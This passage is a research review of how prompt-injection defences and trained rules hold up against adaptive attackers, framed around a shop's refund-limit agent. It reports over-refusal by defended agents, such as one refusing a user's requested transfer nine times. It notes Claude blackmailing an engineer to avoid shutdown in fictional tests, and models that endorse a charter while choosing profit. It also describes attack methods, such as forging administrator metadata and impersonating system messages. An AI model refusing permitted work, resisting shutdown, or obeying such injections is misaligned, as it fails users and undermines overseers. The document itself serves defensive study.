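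Five doctoral students in computer science took the same test, and each scored 100% on every type of item. But the overall scores are hard to interpret. The top band of the models' priming scale runs from 81 to 95, so the students' 100% on those items can't be on the same scale. A high priming score isn't clearly desirable either, because models that carried over more of the theme also broke more of the task's constraints (a correlation of 0.63). The procedural and conditioning scores are better measures of rule-following.

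The five best models achieved procedural success in 93.8% of tasks about surface formatting but only 60.0% of tasks that combined several rules. A real refund policy is closer to the second kind, since it may combine a price limit with a time limit, a receipt requirement and a permitted payment method.

Models were also much worse at learning to hold back (17.6%) than at learning a preference (75.0%). They learned to prefer one file directory in 72% of cases, but learned to avoid jargon in only 4%. The 17.6% isn't an estimate of how often agents would keep to a written limit, such as the shop's refund limit, because in the conditioning items the model has to infer what to avoid from earlier failures or complaints.

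The procedural items test written instructions, not trained habits as their name suggests, because Qin and colleagues did no fine-tuning and the rule is still in the context, which is roughly 500 tokens long, when the model answers. The best models' failure rate of about one in four is therefore evidence about written instructions, as is Kariyappa and Suh's finding that rules lose influence as harmless exchanges accumulate. In Qin and colleagues' preliminary tests, performance dropped sharply as the distracting text grew from about 200 to 500 tokens, and then levelled off.

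Adding an external memory system to the agent didn't reliably help. The procedural score rose from 51 to 60 with MemAgent, but fell from 50 to 44 with MemGPT and from about 51 to 27 with MEM1.

### Taking the instruction away

If training has moved a procedure into the weights, the model should still follow it after the developer deletes its description from the prompt. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, tested this with questions that a model must answer from retrieved documents, which often disagree. The model first judges whether each document supports an answer. It then classifies the disagreement, for example as outdated information or conflicting opinions. Finally, it writes an answer with citations, or a fixed refusal if the evidence is insufficient.

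Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on roughly 900 worked examples of this procedure. They compared each with its untuned original on 736 new questions, under three prompts. The longest prompt, at 1,965 words, describes the whole procedure, and a 195-word version outlines the output. The shortest, at 40 words, gives a brief policy on evidence but omits the steps, the types of disagreement and the citation format.

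The table reports two of their measures under the longest and shortest prompts. Refusal F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's refusals that were warranted and R is the share of the 128 unanswerable questions that it refused. Factual grounding is the share of claims that a suitable document supports and that the model cites properly.

| Model | Prompt | Refusal F1, untuned | Refusal F1, tuned | Grounding, untuned | Grounding, tuned |
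|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,965 words | 0.429 | 0.911 | 0.617 | 0.838 |
| | 40 words | 0.031 | 0.881 | 0.031 | 0.837 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,965 words | 0.367 | 0.905 | 0.851 | 0.812 |
| | 40 words | 0.015 | 0.911 | 0.108 | 0.822 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,965 words | 0.255 | 0.926 | 0.705 | 0.852 |
| | 40 words | 0.015 | 0.934 | 0.074 | 0.857 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,965 words | 0.352 | 0.826 | 0.624 | 0.796 |
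| | 40 words | 0.000 | 0.839 | 0.079 | 0.792 |

Removing the instructions barely affected the tuned models. None of their scores varied by more than 0.034 across the three prompts, which Mishra and colleagues treat as the benchmark's margin of error. The untuned models needed the long prompt to produce well-grounded answers. With it, Qwen2.5-32B scored slightly higher on grounding than its tuned version. But no untuned model reliably refused unanswerable questions under any prompt. Worked examples in the prompt helped somewhat, with three of the models refusing between 32 and 85 of the 128 unanswerable questions.

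The untuned models' near-zero grounding scores exaggerate how badly they did. A claim counts toward the score only if it has a citation, and the short prompt doesn't specify the citation format, so an untuned model was unlikely to use it. Tuning did not consistently improve another measure, whether the response adopted the correct answer; the tuned model did better in seven of twelve comparisons.

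A more serious limitation is that the training examples used all three prompts, including the 40-word one. The test therefore shows that a short, familiar prompt is enough to trigger the procedure, but not what the tuned models would do with a prompt that wasn't in their training examples.

The tuned models also still carry out the procedure in text, writing their judgements of the documents into the context before answering. This seems to matter, because when Mishra and colleagues trained two of the models on the same examples without the written steps, those models did worse on every measure under the short prompt. After training, the model writes its own description of the procedure as it works, in place of the developer's. Its behaviour is therefore less like ACT-R's compiled rule, which has lost its intermediate step.

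### New tasks and new wordings

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, ran a harder test of whether a model's performance is independent of wording. They trained four models, none above 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others whose tasks had not appeared in training. Each dataset came with several templates, which word the same task differently. They recorded the best, worst and average scores across templates, measuring overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

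Training on several templates generally worked better than training on one. The most reliable schedule used a single template in each batch, the group of examples used to calculate one update to the weights. Compared with training on one template throughout, this schedule raised the score on the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3 0.6B. Putting every template for an example into one batch was less effective because the templates' updates conflicted on 57% to 64% of the parameters, with some increasing a parameter and others decreasing it.

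Two more elaborate methods mostly failed to beat these simple schedules. PPCL adds a penalty when a model's output probabilities differ between two wordings of a task. CoIN trains the model to represent prompts with the same meaning similarly. Both had their intended effect during training, but the improvement didn't carry over well. On the two Llama models, for example, PPCL gave the most consistent outputs on tasks from training but lost that advantage on new ones.

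No method came close to removing the effect of wording. The gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance, and on Llama 3.1 8B several multi-template methods lowered the worst score. Larger models might do better.

Mishra and colleagues got much steadier behaviour, probably because they tested their models on the task and prompts used in training. A shop that trains its agent on refunds could expect similar steadiness when staff shorten the refund instructions, but would have less reason to expect it for exchanges or gift cards if the training never covered them.

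### Stating a rule in training or showing it

A model can learn a rule in training from sentences that state it or from examples that follow it. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, made the two conflict. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conversations in which an assistant gave advice about broken objects but always refused to give medical advice. They also included statements, in many phrasings, that the assistant should answer questions about certain body parts. No conversation mentioned those body parts, so the model could follow either the pattern of refusal or the statements when asked about them.

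They compared this model, M, with a model D trained only on the conversations:

effect = s × [log(p_M(advise) / p_M(refuse)) − log(p_D(advise) / p_D(refuse))]

Here s is +1 if the statements favoured giving advice and −1 if they favoured refusing, so a positive effect means that the statements moved the model in that direction. The average effect was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94), which would raise a 1% chance of giving advice to just under 2%, although Meinke and Evans give the resulting chance as 3%. In a second task, the statements had only slightly more influence on a model with 175 billion parameters than on one with 330 million. The models had learned from the statements, but the examples still determined almost all of their behaviour.

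Later experiments found that statements and examples can reinforce each other. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a model first learned from descriptions that a fictional chatbot favoured words beginning with a vowel. It then needed four rounds of training on examples of that style to reach the level that a model without the descriptions reached in seven. Training on examples can also affect what a model states. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky choices could sometimes report that they were risky.

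In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted very similar temptations reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. When the responses in the examples also gave ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

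In another of their experiments, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories of well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They report that improvements from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, and that combining documents with demonstrations appears to work best.

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of training on documents about badly behaved AI tended to disappear after the model was trained for reasoning. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a fictional task in which a model assigns crews to trade routes, either by following a charter of seven rules or by maximising profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about the charter and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. In new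 cases where the two favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that put profit above the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, yet in conversation it still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before. When they trained another model with reinforcement learning instead of worked examples, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose profit.

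The models also learned, though only weakly, to follow rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples. For two such rules, training on the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gain was smaller when the documents described the rules without including cases of a model following them.

The charter task is artificial, and Baines and colleagues say their methods may not match those of the leading companies, which could explain part of the disagreement with Anthropic. Their result is still a warning for the shop. If 2% of the training records show staff approving a $150 refund without a manager, the agent might learn to do the same while still quoting the $100 limit correctly.

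### Rewording and opposition

Training on a procedure can make an agent depend less on how the developer words the prompt, at least for tasks it has practised. This is useful to a shop whose staff rewrite the prompt every few weeks. Mishra and colleagues' tuned models, for example, kept citing documents when the prompt no longer described the format. But no prompt told them to stop, so the result doesn't show whether an agent would keep following a trained procedure when told not to, as when a customer who wants $180 immediately tells it to stop asking the manager.

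Even a test that varied the customers' messages would measure something different from an attack. Let s(x) be the probability that the agent keeps to the limit when it receives message x. Researchers might collect a set W of ordinary refund requests in different wordings and report the average of s, or its lowest value. An adaptive attacker can choose from the set A of everything a customer could write, including false facts and claims of authority. Since W is part of A,

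min s(x) over A ≤ min s(x) over W

so a high score on ordinary requests gives only an upper limit on how well the rule holds against someone searching for the message that breaks it.

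## Does training a behaviour into the weights make it harder to override?

To learn whether a trained habit withstands an attacker who keeps searching for a way past it, researchers have to run that search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in this way. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but these adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

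Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The first used the model's gradients to adjust the attack text. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks. The third kept a pool of attack texts and had a language model mutate the best ones. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest.

### Training on fixed attacks

Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with delimiters and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt sandwiching reminds the model of the user's request by repeating it after the untrusted text. A third defence, Meta SecAlign, changes the weights by fine-tuning the model on examples of injected instructions until it learns to ignore them.

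Nasr and colleagues tested all three defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can redirect agents that use simulated tools. The benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt defences, and Meta SecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate against theirs. The mutating search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both prompt defences and 96% against Meta SecAlign.

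Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original evaluation as far as they could. They also gave the attackers large budgets, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken and not how much work it took. A defence that fell after ten queries and one that fell after a thousand would both end up near 95%. The results therefore can't be used to rank the written defences against the trained one, or to conclude that training is no better than prompting. They do show that a low attack success rate under static attack is no evidence of robustness for either kind.

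The successful attacks also suggest why the defences failed. One attack on prompt sandwiching presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task, so repeating that task did not help. Against the trained defences, the reinforcement-learning attacker mostly impersonated system messages, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the authority a model gives a passage depends largely on how it sounds.

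Nasr and colleagues blame the training data for the weakness of the trained defences. Image-recognition researchers had already learned that training a model against a fixed set of attacks does little to protect it from others. Models became more robust only when researchers searched during training for new attacks on the current version of the model, and they resisted only the types of attack the researchers had searched for.

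### An attacker inside the training loop

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the instruction hierarchy using a dataset called IH-Challenge. Each task begins as a skeleton with three parts: an instruction from a high-ranking role, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that grades the response. A skeleton for the shop might contain the refund limit, a slot for the customer's message, and a program that fails any response granting more than $100.

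The program checks only whether the model followed the high-ranking instruction, so its grade is valid whatever text fills the slot. Guo and colleagues also deliberately kept the tasks easy. If a task involved counting words, an attacker could win by making the model count thousands of them, and no one could tell from the failure which instruction the model had put first.

During training, a second language model without safety guardrails fills the slot. It receives the protected instruction, writes a message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break it, and tests the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini. It uses the grade to revise the message, until it stops or runs out of tries. GPT-5-Mini answers the final message several times, the program grades the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the passing ones more likely. The attacker's weights stay fixed, but its attacks become harder to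 resist because it tests them against an improving target.

A model could pass many of these tasks by refusing whenever it sees a password. Guo and colleagues therefore added tasks in which a request only looks forbidden and refusing counts as a failure, such as one about a password that the prompt describes as not confidential. They also trained a version of the model without the added tasks, and the table compares the two versions. Higher scores are better in every column, including over-refusal.

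| Training tasks | Robustness | Over-refusal tests | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| Without the over-refusal tasks | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |

The second version is ahead by less than two points on both robustness and safety, but it is 16 points less helpful on safety-related conversations.

Training on all the tasks raised average robustness across the 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On Tensor Trust, the prompt-injection game, resistance rose from 76% to 91% when the protected instruction was in the developer message, where the shop's rule would be. The score on OpenAI's internal set of injected tool results rose from 44% to 100%, but the score on the public CyberSecEval 2 benchmark rose only from 88% to 91%. Robustness did not improve when system and developer messages conflicted. The training also made the model slightly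 worse in ordinary use, with its win rate in chat against OpenAI's older o1 falling from 71% to 66%.

### What the human attackers achieved

Most of those tests use fixed attacks. For an adaptive test, Guo and colleagues hired 127 remote workers to attack the model before and after training, and to keep refining their messages. Workers who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type. In a third condition, the trained model also monitored its own responses, and any violation it caught counted as a failed attack.

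| Model | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Success per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.8 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| After training | 265 | 52.4 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| After training, with monitor | 268 | 43.1 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

Both models look safe when success is measured per attempt, but not when it is measured per task. If attempts were independent, at least one of 50 would succeed in 1 − 0.985⁵⁰ = 53% of tasks before training and 1 − 0.996⁵⁰ = 18% after it. The workers made about 33 attempts per task on the original model and 52 on the trained one. With those attempt counts, the formula gives 39% and 19%, but the workers succeeded on only 36.2% and 11.7% of tasks.

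The shortfall is larger for the trained model, and it suggests that attempts are not independent. Successes probably cluster on the tasks where the model is weak, so after a rule has held against 50 attempts, the next one is less likely to succeed than the average attempt. Uneven effort could also explain part of the shortfall, because a few tasks with very many attempts raise the average without adding many successes.

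This is good evidence that training can make a rule harder to override. It compares the same model before and after training, and the attackers adapted to each version. They made more attempts per task on the trained model but succeeded about a third as often. However, the tasks were of types the model had trained on, and they tested what the model wrote, such as whether it revealed a PIN, not what an agent did with a payment function.

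Another experiment shows that the gain can shrink. Guo and colleagues froze the trained model and trained an attacker against it with reinforcement learning. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but succeeded increasingly often as it trained. The monitor slowed the attacker's improvement considerably.

They also tried adding written reminders to both models, including the sandwich defence and an explanation of the hierarchy in the system prompt. Several of these additions, especially the sandwich defence, made the original model more robust but slightly less capable. The trained model gained little robustness from them and lost more capability, and some additions made it less robust. The reminders apparently have some of the same effect as the training, so they help a trained model less.

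The result doesn't support the hypothesis in its original form, though. Training on IH-Challenge teaches the model to obey higher-ranked text, but it doesn't put the shop's refund limit into the weights, so the shop still has to write "$100" in its prompt. Guo and colleagues' safety test also relied on a written policy in the system prompt. With that policy in place, the original model gave unsafe responses in 6.6% of cases and the trained model in 0.7%. The developer can still edit the rule at any time, and a customer is less likely to talk the trained model out of it.

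### Letting the attacker learn as well

Guo and colleagues ended by asking what would happen if the attacker and the defender trained at the same time. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to do this. GPT-Red, a model that writes prompt injections, earns a reward when an attack achieves its goal. The models it attacks earn a reward for resisting and for finishing their original task, so an agent that resists by abandoning the user's request doesn't earn the full reward.

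In each round, the training program takes an ordinary agent task and chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly have planted text, such as the body of an email or part of a web page. GPT-Red may change only a single tool result or a few unprivileged files. It tests drafts on the defender, usually sees how the defender reacted, and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the limits, so GPT-Red can't succeed by editing what a real outsider could never reach.

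Wallace and colleagues first tried this on a small scale, using a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender and the IH-Challenge tasks. They compared an attacker that learned during training with two that didn't, one of which could test its drafts on the defender. The defender improved fastest and ended up most robust when trained against the attacker that learned. This directly supports Nasr and colleagues' view that the attacks have to evolve during training. In other early experiments, an attacker facing a single defender settled on a narrow type of attack, so the full run used many defenders with different weaknesses.

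GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI used roughly as much computing power on it as on the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post about the same work, reports that the model beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public contest, where human attackers had succeeded in 13%. After practising on a simulation, it also got the agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, by forging metadata so that its message appeared to come from an administrator. The shop's agent faces the same threat from a note that claims to come from the manager.

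OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. All the results below are the company's own.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, placed in chat messages | 0.05% succeeded |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the contest | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
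| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain kept out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

The last row matters most because it covers attacks and settings that differ from those in training. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain and all of the agentic coding tasks from training. On the hardest of these tests, close to half of the attacks still worked. Some grading errors prevent any model from scoring 100%, but they are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

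The contest figure of under 4% is a rate per attempt, so an attacker who can keep trying has a better chance than that.

The change was most striking for attacks that forge the model's own reasoning, which Ye and colleagues discovered independently. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), Chris Choquette-Choo of OpenAI compared the method to telling someone that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already checked it. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Training can therefore reduce the effect of this form of role confusion. These figures don't show whether GPT-5.6 became better at identifying who wrote a passage or only learned to recognise a style of attack it had seen many times.

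GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also differ in many ways besides this training, so the comparison is weaker than the before-and-after test of GPT-5-Mini. OpenAI says it checked for over-refusal and loss of capability, and it attributes the gain to better resistance. GPT-Red has had less practice with jailbreaks and with attacks that build up over several turns, so this training has least covered cases such as a customer arguing with the agent for an hour.

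### Training on a rule and then removing it

IH-Challenge and GPT-Red strengthen a model's obedience to written instructions, whereas the hypothesis is about a rule that the model follows without reading it. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, lies between the two. It trains a model in the habit of recalling a written safety policy and reasoning through how to apply it before answering.

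Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, credit this training with better resistance to jailbreaks and less over-refusal. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, think instead that the bet on more reasoning is "not fully paying out". They point to attacks that hijack the reasoning, and to cases in which a model recognises a request as harmful early on and then gradually reasons its way into helping. These cases show that reasoning is a target, but not that a model without this training would do better.

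Wang and colleagues went further and removed the written rule. They gave Qwen3 models a few examples of jailbreaks and of harmless requests that look similar, and had each model write a guideline for telling them apart. Each model revised its guideline four times in response to its mistakes and kept the version that scored best. They then collected good answers that each model gave with the guideline in its prompt, and fine-tuned the model to give those answers without the guideline.

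They tested both forms on the same fixed set of requests, so their results are unusually close to a comparison of the same rule in two places.

| Model | Form of the guideline | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 48.6% | 96.7% |
| | In the prompt | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| | Trained in, then removed | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 52.4% | 96.2% |
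| | In the prompt | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| | Trained in, then removed | 94.3% | 80.9% |

The trained form was about as safe as the written one, slightly worse on the smaller model and slightly better on the larger, but the fine-tuned models refused far more harmless requests. In one case, the fine-tuned model reasoned that a request was harmless and that it should answer, then refused. This is the knowing-doing gap again, except that here the trained habit overrode correct reasoning. Training on more examples raised safety to as much as 98% or 99%, but refusals also rose sharply.

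Wang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models against two adaptive attacks, which are programs that evolve a jailbreak against a particular model. One varies the story around a harmful request, and the other varies text added to it. Each could query the model only about 12 times per request. Fine-tuning reduced the story attack's success rate from 76% to 51% on the 8B model and from 54% to 28% on the 14B model. It reduced the added-text attack's success rate from 84% to 58% on the 8B model and from 82% to 58% on the 14B model. A second stage of training, which taught the model to prefer its correct answers to its incorrect ones, lowered the success rate further in only one of the four cases and raised it in the other three.

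So the habit persists after the rule is removed and offers some protection under attack, but an attacker with a dozen tries still succeeds in a quarter to more than half of cases. Wang and colleagues never ran the adaptive attacks against the models with the guideline in the prompt, which is the comparison needed to test the hypothesis. Their results show that a trained rule resists attack better than no rule, but not whether it resists better than the same rule written in the prompt.

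### Training the model to react as if the attack were absent

Shah and colleagues studied consistency training, which uses pairs of prompts and no stated rule. For the shop, one prompt might contain a normal order and the other the same order with a demand for a refund planted in it. The model learns to behave the same way in both cases.

It can do this at the level of outputs or of internal states. The output version trains the model to write, in response to the prompt with the attack, what it originally wrote in response to the clean one. The activation version compares what happens inside the model just before it begins its answer. Its loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

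L = Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖h(p_attacked)[ℓ, t] − h₀(p_clean)[ℓ, t]‖²

averaged over the training pairs. Here h is the vector of activations in the model during training and h₀ the corresponding vector in the original model. The index ℓ runs over the model's layers, and t over the tokens that end both prompts, typically about six markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. If L were zero, the model would start its answer in the state it would have been in had nobody planted the note.

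Shah and colleagues compared the two versions on five open reasoning models. They then trained a separate attacker by reinforcement learning against each defended model. Attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models without a defence.

On one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, the static and adaptive tests gave opposite rankings. On a static injection benchmark, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against the output version and 29.6% against the activation version. Under adaptive attack, the rates were 57.4% and 37.0%. A developer who relied on the static test would have picked the output version, which was the weaker defence against attackers who adapt.

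The activation version also did better under adaptive injection on three of the other four models. The exception was Phi-4-reasoning, where the output version was more robust but damaged the model's ordinary performance. Neither version gave much protection on Gemma-4-E4B-it. The activation version kept the success rate of adaptive jailbreaks near zero on three models, but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by a few points. The injection tests were simple, with one turn, no tools and an attacker who only wanted the model to print a fixed word, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would behave over a long task.

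Shah and colleagues also replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that argued for complying with a jailbreak. The model with the activation training still refused, while in their example the model with the output training followed the planted reasoning. The refusal seems to depend less on the model's stated reasoning than it does under deliberative alignment, where that reasoning is supposed to determine the response. This is an advantage when an attacker can forge the reasoning, but a drawback when the reasoning is right and the trained habit is wrong.

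Shah and colleagues found that a single direction in the model's activations largely controls the habit. Adding this direction to the original model produced refusals, and subtracting it from the defended model restored compliance. Someone with a copy of the weights could do the same, but not a customer who can only send messages.

### Respect for the hierarchy or aversion to harm?

Most tests of prompt injection give the attacker a harmful goal, such as stealing data. A model can pass them because it gives text in tool results no authority, or because it treats the instruction as genuine but has learned not to leak data. Only the first would stop it from following an injected instruction to do something innocuous.

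In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the first reason by making the attacker's goals harmless. They built 100 scenarios from 249 invented tools. In one, a user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants it to record vital signs in a health tracker. An attack counts as successful only if the agent's next step calls the tool the attacker wanted, with almost exactly the right details.

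The attacker was 16 copies of a language model in eight teams. Each copy could test 20 drafts on the target, 320 in all. The copies started from a library of strategies that had worked before, posted notes on a shared board and looked up the best drafts so far. Kurakin and colleagues varied both the attacking and defending models, and turned off the protections that Google normally runs outside its Gemini models. The table gives the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed.

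| Defending model | Weakest attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 queries | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 queries | Strongest attacker, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

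Robustness in this table depends on the attacker as much as on the defender. Gemini 3.8 Flash looked fairly robust against the weakest attacker but failed in two thirds of scenarios against the strongest, which had the same number of queries. Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust. With its reasoning hidden from the attacker, it resisted the attack in at least 96% of scenarios against every weaker model and in 87% against a copy of itself. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could read that reasoning, Argon resisted in 92%. Small differences mean little, because the same attacker and defender scored 11% in one experiment and 17% in another.

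Letting Argon add each successful method to its library as it moved from one scenario to the next helped it even more, cutting Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance from 34% to 5%. Kurakin and colleagues also noticed that Argon was better than weaker attackers at making the unrelated tool call look necessary for the user's task. Nasr and colleagues' search had used the same idea against prompt sandwiching.

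These numbers are much worse than those from the public contest, where attacks carried over from human contestants succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. Part of the difference may be that the swarm pursued harmless goals, which don't trigger the models' trained aversion to harm. But the swarm also adapted its attacks to each model, whereas the contest attacks were already fixed when they were tried on these models. Kurakin and colleagues didn't test the same attacker with harmful goals in the same scenarios, so they don't measure how much the aversion contributes.

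The closest thing to such a test is a smaller experiment on AgentDojo, where the attacker's goals are malicious. GLM-5.3's attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in only 6 of 80 scenarios (7.5%), compared with about 89% when the goals were harmless. We would expect a gap in this direction if aversion to harm is a large part of why the model resists. However, the attacker had 25 queries on AgentDojo instead of 150, and Google's external protections were on, so either difference might explain the gap.

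The table also doesn't show what training contributed to Argon's lead over the Flash models, since Kurakin and colleagues compared finished products rather than one model before and after training. They conclude that developers shouldn't rely only on hardening the model.

Harmless goals are the more relevant test for the shop. Refunding customers is part of the agent's job, so a model that has learned to avoid harm has no reason to hesitate over a $180 refund. It has to notice that the shop's limit outranks the message asking for the money. In Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios, the planted action had nothing to do with what the user wanted. A planted refund may be harder to spot, because the agent already has a reason to call the refund function.

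## How do trained habits misfire, and how can they be exploited?

A developer who trains a model to ask a manager about large refunds chooses the examples, but doesn't choose which feature of them the model will respond to. Suppose every training case in which the agent asks the manager involves a request for a refund of more than $100, and every other case concerns delivery dates or coat sizes. The model could learn the shop's rule, which is to ask before paying out more than $100, or it could learn to ask whenever the word "refund" appears. Both rules give the right response in every training case, so the examples don't favour either, and any difference in behaviour appears only after training.

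| Request to the agent | The shop's rule | A habit tied to the word "refund" |
|---|---|---|
| A refund of $180 that no manager has approved | Ask the manager | Asks the manager |
| A "goodwill credit" of $180 to the customer's card, also unapproved | Ask the manager | Pays |
| A refund of $40 | Pay | Asks the manager |

Researchers call this shortcut learning. The last row shows over-refusal, which annoys customers. The middle row is more dangerous because a customer can bypass the habit just by giving the payment another name.

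Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, state when to expect a shortcut. Let x be a prompt, z its training label (attack or harmless) and φ(x) a surface feature, such as a keyword or a position in the text. A model can minimise its training loss by relying on φ when

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

where I(a; b) is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. This condition is stricter than it needs to be. In the refund example the word and the shop's rule predict the label equally well, and a model may still settle on the word because it is easier to detect.

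### Refusing harmless requests

Li and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in two older open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, after fine-tuning them against prompt injection with two methods. StruQ separates instructions from data with reserved delimiters and trains the model to follow only the instructions. SecAlign trains the model to prefer responses that ignore an injected instruction. All the test prompts were harmless.

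In the training data, attacks usually come late in the prompt, after a legitimate task. To test whether the models had learned to refuse requests in that position, Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt. On a broad general-knowledge test, the original Llama 3 refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After StruQ training, it refused 6% and 90%. Mistral with SecAlign refused 1.1% and 89.6%. A customer who asks a shop's agent about a delivery and then about a refund in the same message could have the second question refused.

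The evidence that keywords cause false refusals is weaker than the summary of Li and colleagues' paper implies. The summary reports that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%, but that figure comes from separate filters that screen prompts before the model reads them. The filter with the largest increase rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of a set that contained words common in attacks. It still rejected 47.7% of the set after Li and colleagues removed those words, so something else about the prompts caused most of the increase. For another filter, removing the words cut rejections from 53.9% to 23.8%. The fine-tuned models refused at most about 12 percentage points more of these prompts than the original models did, and one fine-tuned model refused none.

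### The cost to an agent

A false refusal can do more damage in an agent, because later steps depend on earlier ones. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested fine-tuned models on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no real attacks, but they added attack-like phrases at random to some tool results. Each agent had up to ten steps. If it refused or wrote an unusable tool call, the program prompted it to retry.

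| Model | Defence training | Valid first actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The added phrases can't explain the failures in the third column, because the agent takes its first action before it has read any tool result. Models with StruQ mostly wrote malformed calls. Models with SecAlign refused to use their tools, even to find a report in a folder. In one banking task, Mistral with SecAlign checked the user's balance and then refused nine times to make the transfer the user had requested. Li and Zhao think the sum of money in the tool result set off the refusals, which would be a serious fault in an agent that handles refunds.

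Agents sometimes recovered from early failures, although the paper describes these failures as unrecoverable. Llama 3 with StruQ got its first action wrong in more than three quarters of tasks and still completed 80% of them, so retrying usually worked for that model, but it rarely worked for Mistral.

Li and Zhao also tested security with 289 attacks and 61 harmless technical passages. The original Llama 3 refused 82.7% of the attacks and none of the harmless passages. With StruQ, it refused 37.4% of the attacks and 70.5% of the harmless passages. With SecAlign, it refused 26.7% of the attacks and 24.6% of the harmless passages. Both kinds of training seem to have made the model less likely to refuse attacks and more likely to refuse harmless text.

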